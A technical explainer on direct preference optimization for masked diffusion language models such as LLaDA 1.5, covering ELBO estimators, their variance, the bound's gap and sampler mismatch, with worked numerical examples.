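# Direct preference optimization for diffusion language models: ELBO estimates and how to reduce their variance

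## Background: diffusion language models and learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people or another model have judged one response better than the other. Diffusion language models write a response by filling in many of its words at once, over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. DPO grew out of work on left-to-right models and relies on the exact probability of a response, which can be calculated for those models with little computation. This probability cannot be easily calculated for diffusion models, which causes most of the difficulty in applying DPO to them.

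### Exact probabilities in autoregressive models

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the log-probability of the whole response is therefore a plain sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

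If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 and log-probability −2.53. Logarithms here and below are natural.

Writing a response this way is slow because the model generates one token at a time. Scoring an existing response is fast because all its tokens are known, so the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, can process every position in parallel. This parallelism also makes training efficient (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). One forward pass, or run of the network over the text, yields all $L$ terms of the sum.

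### How masked diffusion works

Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually destroys data. For images the destruction is random noise on the pixels. For text the usual choice is masking, which replaces tokens with a special blank symbol; Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe masked diffusion as the basis of most open-source diffusion language models. (Google's DiffusionGemma is an exception. It swaps tokens for random other tokens.)

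The forward process corrupts text by masking each token independently with probability $t$, where the timestep $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $t = 0$ the text is intact, and at $t = 1$ every token is masked. At $t = 0.3$, a ten-token text has three masked tokens on average, though a given sample may have one or five.

Training fits a network, the mask predictor, to recover masked tokens. Given a partly masked text, the mask predictor outputs a probability for every possible token at every masked position in one pass, using the visible tokens on both sides. For each training text, the procedure draws $t$ at random, masks the text at that rate, and sums the log-probabilities that the mask predictor gives to the true tokens behind the masks. It divides the sum by $t$, since a lightly masked text contributes few terms, and adjusts the network to raise the result. This closely resembles the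 training of BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model, except that BERT masks a fixed share of the tokens. Masking a random share makes the average training score a lower bound on the log-probability of the text, which makes the mask predictor a proper generative model.

Generation, called the reverse process, runs the other way. It starts from a fully masked response whose length the user sets in advance. To go from timestep $t$ to a smaller timestep $s$, the sampler fills in every mask, then re-masks a fraction $s/t$ of the new tokens. With eight tokens and four equal steps, for example, the first step goes from $t = 1$ to $s = 0.75$, so the sampler fills eight positions, re-masks six and keeps two. The second goes from 0.75 to 0.5, so it fills the six remaining positions, re-masks four and keeps two more. No masks are left after the fourth step.

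In theory the sampler should choose at random which tokens to re-mask, but in practice it usually re-masks the ones to which the mask predictor gave the lowest probability. More steps take longer and generally give better text. One reason is that the sampler picks the tokens within a step independently, so they can clash. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would be fine.

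### LLaDA 8B

The most important model for what follows is LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the base model scored 65.9, compared with 65.4 for Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored lower than LLaMA3, at 49.8 compared with 57.6.

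Nie and colleagues then taught the model to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning, training it further with three passes over 4.5 million pairs of prompts and example responses. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, except that it masks only tokens of the response and leaves the prompt intact. The mask predictor thus learns to fill in a response given its prompt, and preference training uses the probability of a response given its prompt.

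LLaDA 8B Instruct was fine-tuned but had no preference training or reinforcement learning, which Nie and colleagues give as the reason it performed slightly worse than LLaMA3 8B Instruct. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a later model of the same size, trained on 12 trillion tokens but also without reinforcement learning.

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the LLaDA line of diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. In October 2026, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced the commercial model Mercury 3, which writes over 1,000 tokens per second and outperforms the fast autoregressive models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model with as many parameters, as much data and as much computing power as the largest autoregressive models. They also note that LLaDA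 has become the default model for research on post-training because it is open.

### From preferences to a loss

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers to imitate, but it is often easier to have people judge which of two answers is better. A preference pair records one such judgment as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

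To learn from these judgments one needs some account of how they come about. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

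The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. First a separate network, the reward model, learns $r$ from the preference pairs. Then reinforcement learning trains the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, to produce responses with high reward. Left unchecked, the policy would drift towards odd text that happens to fool the reward model, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start:

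$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

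Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from a known fact, that this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ shifts the reference's probabilities towards high reward, and $Z(x)$ normalizes them to sum to 1. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

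As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a probability for each human judgment in terms of the policy and the reference alone, and training can maximize it directly. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. With $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the policy's gain over the reference on a response $y$, it reads

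$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\, g(y_w) - g(y_l) \,] \big)$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference on each response since training began, not on how probable the response is outright. It has no separate penalty because the reference carries the KL constraint implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much movement a given level of confidence requires. For the model to assign a human judgment a 95% probability, the number inside $\sigma$ must reach about 3, so the bracket must reach 15 if $\beta$ is 0.2 but only 6 if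 $\beta$ is 0.5. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy move further. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, while the 2025 preprint of *LLaDA 1.5* has 0.2.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training the policy and the reference give the following log-probabilities to a pair of responses. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Policy | Reference | Policy minus reference |
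|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected | −36 | −35 | −1 |

The bracket in the loss is 2 − (−1) = 3. With $\beta = 0.2$, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.6, $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference were identical, the bracket was 0 and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. The policy has improved on this pair even though it still assigns a far higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one (−36 against −40).

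The example also shows how small the useful signal is. The four log-probabilities are around −40, and the loss depends on a difference of 3 between them. Estimating the first entry as −45 instead of −40 would have changed the bracket to −2 and made the policy appear to get the pair wrong.

### Probabilities that a masked diffusion model cannot compute

An autoregressive model fills in the table above with four forward passes, one for each entry. A masked diffusion language model can't compute an entry in one pass, because it can generate the same response by filling in the tokens in many different orders. Take the two-token response "she sells", again with invented numbers. If the sampler fills in "she" first, with probability 0.5, and then "sells", with probability 0.4, the product is 0.20. If it starts with "sells", at 0.1, and adds "she", at 0.9, the product is 0.09. The products differ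 because the network sees different text in each order, and nothing forces its predictions to be consistent. If the sampler picks either order with equal chance, the probability of the response is the average, 0.145.

Two orders are easy to check, but ten tokens can be filled in one at a time in 3,628,800 orders, and there are more if the sampler can fill in several at once. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at more than $L!$ for a response of $L$ tokens, and each order requires its own series of forward passes.

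Turok and colleagues also found a partial solution. If the sampler follows a fixed rule, such as always keeping the most confident tokens, then only one order can lead to a given response, and replaying it gives the exact probability under that rule. This takes one forward pass per generation step. For a 256-token response generated one token per step, that means 256 passes for each entry in the table, or 1,024 for every preference pair used in training. They propose the method for evaluating models, where this much computation is more practical.

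The alternative is Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces an average over a huge number of cases with an average over a few random ones. For example, someone could estimate the average face of a fair die, which is 3.5, by rolling it four times and taking the mean. The estimate would vary from attempt to attempt. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. The variance is about 2.9 for a single roll and a quarter of that, about 0.7, for the mean of four independent rolls. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of the estimates over many attempts. The mean of four fair rolls has no bias. If the person misread every six as a five, the estimates would average 3.33, and more rolls would not correct the error.

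DPO needs four log-probabilities for each preference pair: those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Computing any of them exactly for a masked diffusion language model takes too much compute to be practical in training. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each with a random estimate of a lower bound, the ELBO, so the loss for the same pair changes with every new draw of masks.

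## Estimating how probable a response is

*LLaDA 1.5* replaces the log-probability with a lower bound, the same quantity that pretraining raises in a masked diffusion model. This is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because statisticians call the probability that a model gives to observed data its "evidence". Estimating it for a response means masking some of the tokens, running the mask predictor to get the probabilities of the true ones, and scaling the result up to the full length of the response. The masks can be chosen in two ways that give the same estimate on average, but one is much noisier than the other.

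### Two forms of the ELBO

Form A is the training score from the previous section, with masks only in the response. Write $p_\theta$ for the mask predictor and $y_t$ for a copy of the response with each token masked independently with probability $t$. The ELBO is the average score over all possible draws of $t$ and the masks:

$$B(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U[0,1]} \, \mathbb{E}_{y_t} \left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_t) \right]$$

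At $t = 0.25$, for example, only about a quarter of the tokens contribute, so dividing by $t$ makes their sum count four times.

Form B fixes the number of masks instead. It draws a whole number $l$ from 1 to $L$, each equally likely, and masks exactly $l$ of the $L$ tokens, chosen at random:

$$B(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l \sim U\{1, \dots, L\}} \, \mathbb{E}_{y_l} \left[ \frac{L}{l} \sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_l) \right]$$

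The expression in brackets is $L$ times the average log-probability of the masked tokens. This is like surveying $l$ people and multiplying their average answer by $L$ to estimate the total for a population of $L$.

### A response of two tokens

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the mask predictor gives each true token a probability of 0.5 when both are masked and 0.8 when the other is visible. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693 and −0.223.

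| Tokens masked | Chance in Form A | Result in Form A | Chance in Form B | Result in Form B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| One | 1/3 | −0.223 / $t$ | 1/2 | −0.446 |
| Both | 1/3 | −1.386 / $t$ | 1/2 | −1.386 |

Form B has only two possible results, and their mean is −0.916. Form A has the same mean. At a given $t$, it masks both tokens with probability $t^2$ and exactly one with probability $2t(1-t)$, so its average result is $-1.386\,t - 0.446\,(1-t)$. Averaging this over $t$ gives −0.916.

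Individual estimates from Form A, however, are much more scattered. A third of the time it masks nothing and returns 0, which would mean the response has probability 1. When it draws $t = 0.1$, it returns −2.23 if it masks one token and −13.86 if it masks both. The latter is about fifteen times the correct value.

### Why the two forms agree

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that the averages agree for responses of any length. Take one particular set of $l$ masked positions. Form A produces exactly this set with probability $t^l (1-t)^{L-l}$ and then divides by $t$. Averaged over $t$, the set therefore carries a weight of

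$$\int_0^1 t^{\,l-1} (1-t)^{L-l} \, dt = \frac{(l-1)! \, (L-l)!}{L!} = \frac{1}{l \binom{L}{l}}$$

where $\binom{L}{l}$ is the number of ways to choose $l$ positions out of $L$. Form B draws the count $l$ with probability $1/L$, draws this set among all sets of that size with probability $1/\binom{L}{l}$, and multiplies by $L/l$. The product is the same weight. Since this holds for every set of positions, the two averages are equal.

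The equivalence also holds reasonably well in training. Ou and colleagues trained models of about GPT-2's size on four versions of the loss that are equal in theory, including Form A. The models' perplexities on the LAMBADA test set, where lower is better, ranged from 49.6 to 51.7. Ou and colleagues attribute the differences to how each version estimates gradients from finite data.

### Why an exact count is less noisy

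Form A masks a share $t$ of the tokens on average, but the actual share varies by chance, and Nie and colleagues attribute its extra noise to this mismatch. Suppose every token in a 100-token response has a log-probability of −1 no matter which other tokens are visible, so the correct value is −100. At $t = 0.05$, Form A masks five tokens on average but could easily mask three or seven, which would make it return −60 or −140. Form B returns −100 every time because it divides by the number of tokens it actually masked.

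In the two-token example, Form B has a variance of 0.22, while Form A's variance is infinite because of small values of $t$. When $t$ is small, the chance of masking exactly one token is proportional to $t$, but the square of the resulting estimate is proportional to $1/t^2$. Their product is proportional to $1/t$, and its integral down to zero diverges. The same argument applies to longer responses. Keeping $t$ above 0.001 reduces Form A's variance in the example to about 1.67, still more than seven times that of Form B.

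For this reason, *LLaDA 1.5* uses Form B. So does *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains on responses individually labeled good or bad instead of on pairs.

Form B still has two sources of randomness: how many tokens are masked (the masking level) and which ones. In their analysis of training variance in *Bringing Stability to Diffusion*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that autoregressive models have neither. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) measured both sources for the ELBO and found that the masking level accounted for most of the variance. The mask predictor has a much easier task when few tokens are masked than when nearly all are.

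### An average over orders

The ELBO has another reading, which explains why it is a lower bound. Put the $L$ tokens of a response in a random order $\pi$ and let the mask predictor fill them in one at a time. The log-probability of the response along that order is a sum of $L$ terms, just as for an autoregressive model. The ELBO is the average of this sum over all orders:

$$B(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \left[ \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\big(y_{\pi(k)} \mid x, \, y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(k-1)}\big) \right]$$

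This matches Form B. When $l$ tokens are still masked, each is equally likely to come next in a random order, so that step contributes the average log-probability of the $l$ masked tokens. Every order has one step for each $l$ from $L$ down to 1. Form B picks one of these $L$ steps at random, computes its average contribution in a single forward pass, and multiplies by $L$. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2021), which generalized earlier models that generate in any order, traces the shortcut of sampling one component of the bound, instead of computing the whole bound, to diffusion models.

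The actual probability of the response is the average of its probabilities along the different orders. The ELBO averages their logarithms instead. Because the logarithm curves downwards, an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_\pi \big[ p(y \mid x, \pi) \big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \big[ \log p(y \mid x, \pi) \big] = B(y \mid x)$$

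The response "she sells" from the previous section had probability 0.20 in one order and 0.09 in the other. Its log-probability is log 0.145, or −1.93. The ELBO is the mean of log 0.20 and log 0.09, which is −2.01.

The gap between the ELBO and the response's log-probability depends on how much the probability varies with the order in which tokens are unmasked. In the example with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, both orders give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the ELBO is exactly log 0.4. A perfectly trained mask predictor would give the response the same probability in every order, so there would be no gap.

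For a real model the gap is hard to measure, since the ELBO alone gives no indication of how much higher the log-probability lies. Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, therefore add a bound from above. For any positive guess $b$ at the probability $p$ of a text,

$$\log p \leq \log b + \frac{p - b}{b}$$

with equality when the guess is right. For "she sells", a guess of 0.13 gives an upper bound of −1.92, so the true value must lie between −2.01 and −1.92.

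*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes the ELBO as a tight substitute for the log-probability in practice, and cites its success in evaluating models and in DPO. That evidence is indirect, because a method can work well even if the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability is large. Whether the gap harms DPO also depends on how much of it cancels between the four terms of the loss.

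The bound also assumes that text is generated in random order. Samplers that keep the tokens the model predicts with the highest confidence, as LLaDA's usually does, can give the same response a different probability. The ELBO may then be higher or lower than the log of that probability.

### The estimator and its cost

Estimating the ELBO takes one forward pass per masked copy, and the estimates average to the ELBO exactly. The log-probability can also be estimated directly by sampling a few orders, averaging their probabilities and taking the logarithm. However, each order that unmasks one token at a time needs $L$ forward passes, and Ivanov and colleagues note that the result is biased. With two random orders, the estimates for "she sells" would average −1.97 instead of −1.93.

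*LLaDA 1.5* averages over several copies. It draws $n_t$ timesteps and, for each one, $n_y$ independent sets of masks. Writing $\ell$ for the result from a single masked copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{B} = \frac{1}{n_t \, n_y} \, \sum_{j=1}^{n_t} \, \sum_{k=1}^{n_y} \ell\big(y^{(j,k)}, t^{(j)}\big)$$

The formula uses timesteps, but the same scheme works for Form B, where the masked share $l/L$ takes the place of $t$. In full, the procedure is:

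1. Draw a count $l$ from 1 to $L$.
2. Choose $l$ positions in the response at random and mask them.
3. Run the mask predictor on the prompt and the masked response.
4. Add up the log-probabilities of the true tokens at the masked positions and multiply by $L/l$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n_y$ copies with this count.
6. Repeat everything for $n_t$ counts and average all the results.

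The estimator is unbiased because each of the $n = n_t \times n_y$ results has the ELBO as its expected value, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds even though copies with the same count are not independent. How $n$ is divided between timesteps and masks affects only the variance.

In the example with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, averaging over two counts with one set of masks each gives an estimate of −1.386 a quarter of the time, −0.446 a quarter of the time, and −0.916 half the time. The mean is still −0.916, but the variance falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

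Each estimate takes $n$ forward passes, and a preference pair needs four estimates, so the total is $4n$. With the eight copies that *LLaDA 1.5* uses by default, that makes 32 passes per pair, compared with four for an autoregressive model. (The passes can run in parallel, since no masked copy depends on another.)

### How many samples a stable estimate needs

The most direct evidence comes from multiple-choice benchmarks, where a model's answer is often taken to be the candidate with the highest log-probability given the question. If the estimates are too noisy, a wrong answer can score highest by chance. In their tests of LLaDA, Nie and colleagues needed more than 1,000 masked copies for stable results with Form A, but only 128 with Form B.

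A single copy was enough on benchmarks such as MMLU, where the answer is one token. In that case, Form B always masks that token and returns its exact log-probability, so the estimate has no randomness.

Later work has mostly kept this protocol. *A2D* (2025) used 128 samples to evaluate Dream, another diffusion language model, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) still follows LLaDA's method. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) tried to make Form A more efficient by spacing the timesteps evenly between 0 and 1 instead of drawing them at random. Accurate estimates still took at least 256 samples, which the paper calls "unbearably slow".

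Some results also suggest how much using a very small sample reduces accuracy. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (2026) proposes an alternative score, DiSE, that takes about as much computation as one masked copy. With LLaDA 8B Instruct, DiSE beat the one-copy estimate by 23.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 8.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. It was also more accurate than an estimate from 32 copies.

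Training must use far fewer copies than evaluation. Using 128 for each estimate would take 512 forward passes per preference pair, plus the gradient computation for the policy. Even the eight copies in *LLaDA 1.5* require roughly eight times as much computation as one.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how much error remains. Suppose the average log-probability of a masked token in a 100-token response falls steadily from −0.1, when almost everything is visible, to −0.7, when everything is masked. The ELBO is then about −40, close to the entries in the previous section's DPO example. With Form B, the random choice of $l$ alone gives a one-copy estimate a standard deviation of about 17. Averaging eight copies with independent counts reduces this to about 6, and averaging 128 reduces it to about 1.5. For comparison, the DPO loss in the previous section's example had to detect a difference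 of 3.

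## Building the preference loss from four ELBOs

*LLaDA 1.5* replaces each of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with an ELBO. Even if all four ELBOs were computed exactly, the result would not quite be DPO, because a lower bound can change differently from the log-probability it bounds, and because LLaDA usually doesn't fill in tokens in the random order that the ELBO assumes.

### The loss and its gradient

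Write $B_\theta(y)$ for the policy's ELBO on a response and $B_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference's, leaving out the prompt. The preference score and the loss for one pair are

$$s = \beta \big[ B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w) \big] - \beta \big[ B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l) \big], \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(s)$$

The score is positive when the policy's ELBO has risen more on the chosen response than on the rejected one since training began.

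The slope of $-\log \sigma(s)$ is $-\sigma(-s)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \, \ell = -\,\sigma(-s) \; \beta \, \big[ \nabla_\theta B_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta B_\theta(y_l) \big]$$

Each training step moves against this gradient, raising the chosen response's ELBO and lowering the rejected one's. The reference model's parameters never change, so its ELBOs contribute no gradient and affect the update only through $\sigma(-s)$, a single weight for the whole pair. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when $s = 0$, and 0.35 when $s = 0.6$, as in the earlier worked example. It is 0.05 for a pair that the policy already gets clearly right, with $s = 3$, and 0.95 for one that it gets clearly wrong, with $s = -3$.

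The gradient of an ELBO is an average, over random maskings, of the kind of gradient used in supervised fine-tuning. An update on a preference pair therefore combines a fine-tuning step towards the chosen response with one away from the rejected response. Only the policy's $2n$ of the $4n$ forward passes for a pair need a backward pass, which saves some computation.

### Whether the gaps cancel

Let $G(y) = \log \pi(y) - B(y)$ be the gap between a response's log-probability and its ELBO. The score that exact log-probabilities would give is then

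$$s_{\text{exact}} = s + \beta \Big( \big[ G_\theta(y_w) - G_{\text{ref}}(y_w) \big] - \big[ G_\theta(y_l) - G_{\text{ref}}(y_l) \big] \Big)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both brackets are zero and the ELBO-based score is exactly right. After that, the score is wrong only if training changes the gap by different amounts on the two responses. A gap that stays at 10 doesn't affect the score, and if the gap grows by 2 on both responses, the changes cancel.

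*LLaDA 1.5* gives two reasons for the substitution. The first is that the gap is small in well-trained models. The 2025 preprint called the gap "negligible"; the published version says it "can be small" but still uses "negligible" where it introduces the loss. The three papers cited for this date from 2015 to 2020 and mostly concern images. The argument also applies better to the reference model than to the policy. A perfectly trained mask predictor has no gap, but preference training moves the policy away from what it learned in pretraining and lowers the probability of rejected responses that may be fluent.

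The other reason is the form of the loss. It is symmetric, so any change shared by the two gaps cancels. The log-sigmoid is also smooth, with a slope always below 1, so an error in the score changes the loss by no more than the error itself, and the weight $\sigma(-s)$ by at most a quarter of it. Suppose the gap on the rejected response grows by 1 more than the gap on the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.2$, the score is off by 0.2, the loss by less than 0.2 and the weight by at most 0.05. We can't tell from these limits how much the changes in the two gaps differ.

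In an invented example of what can go wrong, "she sells" is the rejected response, with the probabilities used earlier, and training leaves the chosen response unchanged. When both words are masked, training raises the probability of "she" from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers that of "sells" from 0.1 to 0.01. The other two predictions stay the same.

| Rejected response | Reference | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
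| Probability with "she" first | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | |
| Probability with "sells" first | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | |
| Log of the average probability | −1.93 | −1.87 | +0.06 |
| ELBO | −2.01 | −2.96 | −0.95 |
| Gap | 0.08 | 1.09 | +1.01 |

The policy has become slightly more likely to produce the rejected response, but the ELBO for that response has fallen sharply. With $\beta = 0.2$, the score is 0.19, whereas exact log-probabilities would give −0.01. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, as if the policy had improved on this pair.

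The example is extreme, but there is reason to expect errors in this direction, because an ELBO averages logarithms and is therefore most sensitive to the orders in which a response is least likely. *SPG* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models, illustrates this with a two-token response whose ELBO is $\frac{1}{2}(\log a + \log b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two of the model's predicted probabilities. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1/(2a)$, so the smaller probability dominates the gradient.

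For a chosen response, this helps. Raising the ELBO mostly lifts the least likely orders, which brings the orders' probabilities closer together and narrows the gap. For a rejected response, training mostly pushes down orders that were already unlikely and contributed little to the response's probability, which widens the gap. Both changes raise the score, so it overstates the policy's progress. As the score rises, the weight $\sigma(-s)$ falls, so the pair may also be down-weighted too early. In a real network, each parameter affects many predictions, so the effect could be weaker than in the two-token case.

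The difference between the two responses also follows from the ELBO being a lower bound. Raising a response's ELBO to −30 guarantees that its log-probability is at least −30, but lowering an ELBO to −50 doesn't guarantee that the log-probability falls, since it can lie anywhere above −50. *SPG* therefore uses the ELBO only for responses that training should make more likely, and an upper bound for the others.

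### Evidence on the size of the gap

*LLaDA 1.5* does not measure the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood on LLaDA, either before or after preference training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* describes the ELBO as tight in practice, while Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, call the gap "non-negligible" and cite reports that it can degrade performance in reinforcement learning.

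Tang and colleagues developed a method that trains the mask predictor directly towards a reward-adjusted version of its own predictions, without using the ELBO as a stand-in for the probability of a response. On planning tasks with Dream-7B, its accuracy was up to 19.6% higher than that of the best earlier ELBO-based methods. With LLaDA 8B, the gains on planning, mathematics and coding ranged from 0.6% to 5%. These results are consistent with the gap being harmful, but they don't isolate its effect, because the new method changes the whole loss and also avoids the decoding-order problem described below.

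Reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to the gap than DPO. Many of its methods multiply a reward by the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, so errors in the log-probability are exponentiated. In the "she sells" example, the true ratio is 1.07, but the ELBO estimate is 0.39. In DPO, the same error shifts the score by 0.2.

Whether the gap harms DPO depends on how much it changes between the start and end of preference training, measured separately on chosen and rejected responses. Measuring only the reference's gap is not enough, since a large gap can be harmless. The gap is about half the variance of the log-probability across orders, as long as that variance is not too large. For "she sells" under the reference, this rule gives 0.080, and the actual gap is 0.078. Scoring responses along individual orders is too slow for training but feasible for a few hundred pairs,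 so it should be possible to estimate the change in the gap on a small sample.

Even when the gap is large, the ELBO-based loss remains a reasonable way to learn from judgments. It treats $\beta[B_\theta(y) - B_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ as the reward of a response and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the data. However, it no longer has DPO's guarantee that the best policy under the loss also solves the original problem of maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

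### Random order in training, another order in use

The mismatch in filling order would remain even if the gap were zero. Besides keeping the most confident tokens, deployed models often divide the response into blocks and complete them from left to right. Tang and colleagues point out that this also departs from the sampler the ELBO describes.

In the "she sells" example, a left-to-right sampler always fills in "she" first, so it produces the rejected response with probability 0.20 before training and 0.30 afterwards. The sampler has become 50% more likely to produce the rejected response, even though that response's ELBO has fallen by 0.95.

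Block-by-block decoding also gives the mask predictor inputs that are rare in preference training. Halfway through a 256-token response, the first 128 tokens are visible and the last 128 are masked. Preference training masks tokens at random across the whole response, which almost never produces this pattern.

*LLaDA 1.5* compares the model before and after preference training under three samplers, on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions). The first sampler, the original reverse process, is the closest of the three to what the ELBO assumes.

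| Sampler | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reverse process | 53.2 → 55.7 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 55.2 → 59.4 |
| Keeping the most confident tokens | 69.4 → 70.3 | 49.4 → 47.0 | 62.2 → 60.1 |
| Block by block | 78.6 → 83.3 | 47.6 → 52.4 | 61.7 → 66.2 |

Training on random maskings transfers to block-by-block decoding, where scores rose by 4.5 to 4.8 points, as much as under the original process. With confidence-based decoding over the whole response, two of the three scores fell. The mismatch between training and decoding could be the cause, although the drop on HumanEval is only four of its 164 problems. Block-by-block decoding matters most in practice for this model because it gave the best LLaDA 1.5 scores on all nine benchmarks, with blocks of 16 to 128 tokens.

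It is possible to write an ELBO for a sampler that does not choose positions at random. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025) weights the log-probability of each masked token by the chance that the sampler would fill in that position next, and adds a correction term. If the sampler chooses uniformly, the correction vanishes and the usual ELBO returns. Such bounds are harder to estimate. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) derives one for a learned filling order, but still trains on randomly masked texts because they are much easier to sample than texts masked along the learned order. (Some preference methods do follow the actual decoding path, at a higher cost.)

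### Diffusion-DPO for images

The same problem arose earlier with image generators. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to them with Diffusion-DPO, which handles the average over timesteps differently from LLaDA 1.5.

An image diffusion model removes noise in $T$ steps, so the probability of an image depends on every path of noisy intermediate images that could lead to it. As *PopAlign* (2024) explains, Diffusion-DPO assigns the reward to a whole path instead of only to the final image. The log-probability of a path is easy to compute because it is a sum over steps. But the loss contains an average over the paths by which the policy could have produced the image, and sampling those is intractable. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with paths from the forward process, which adds noise to the image.

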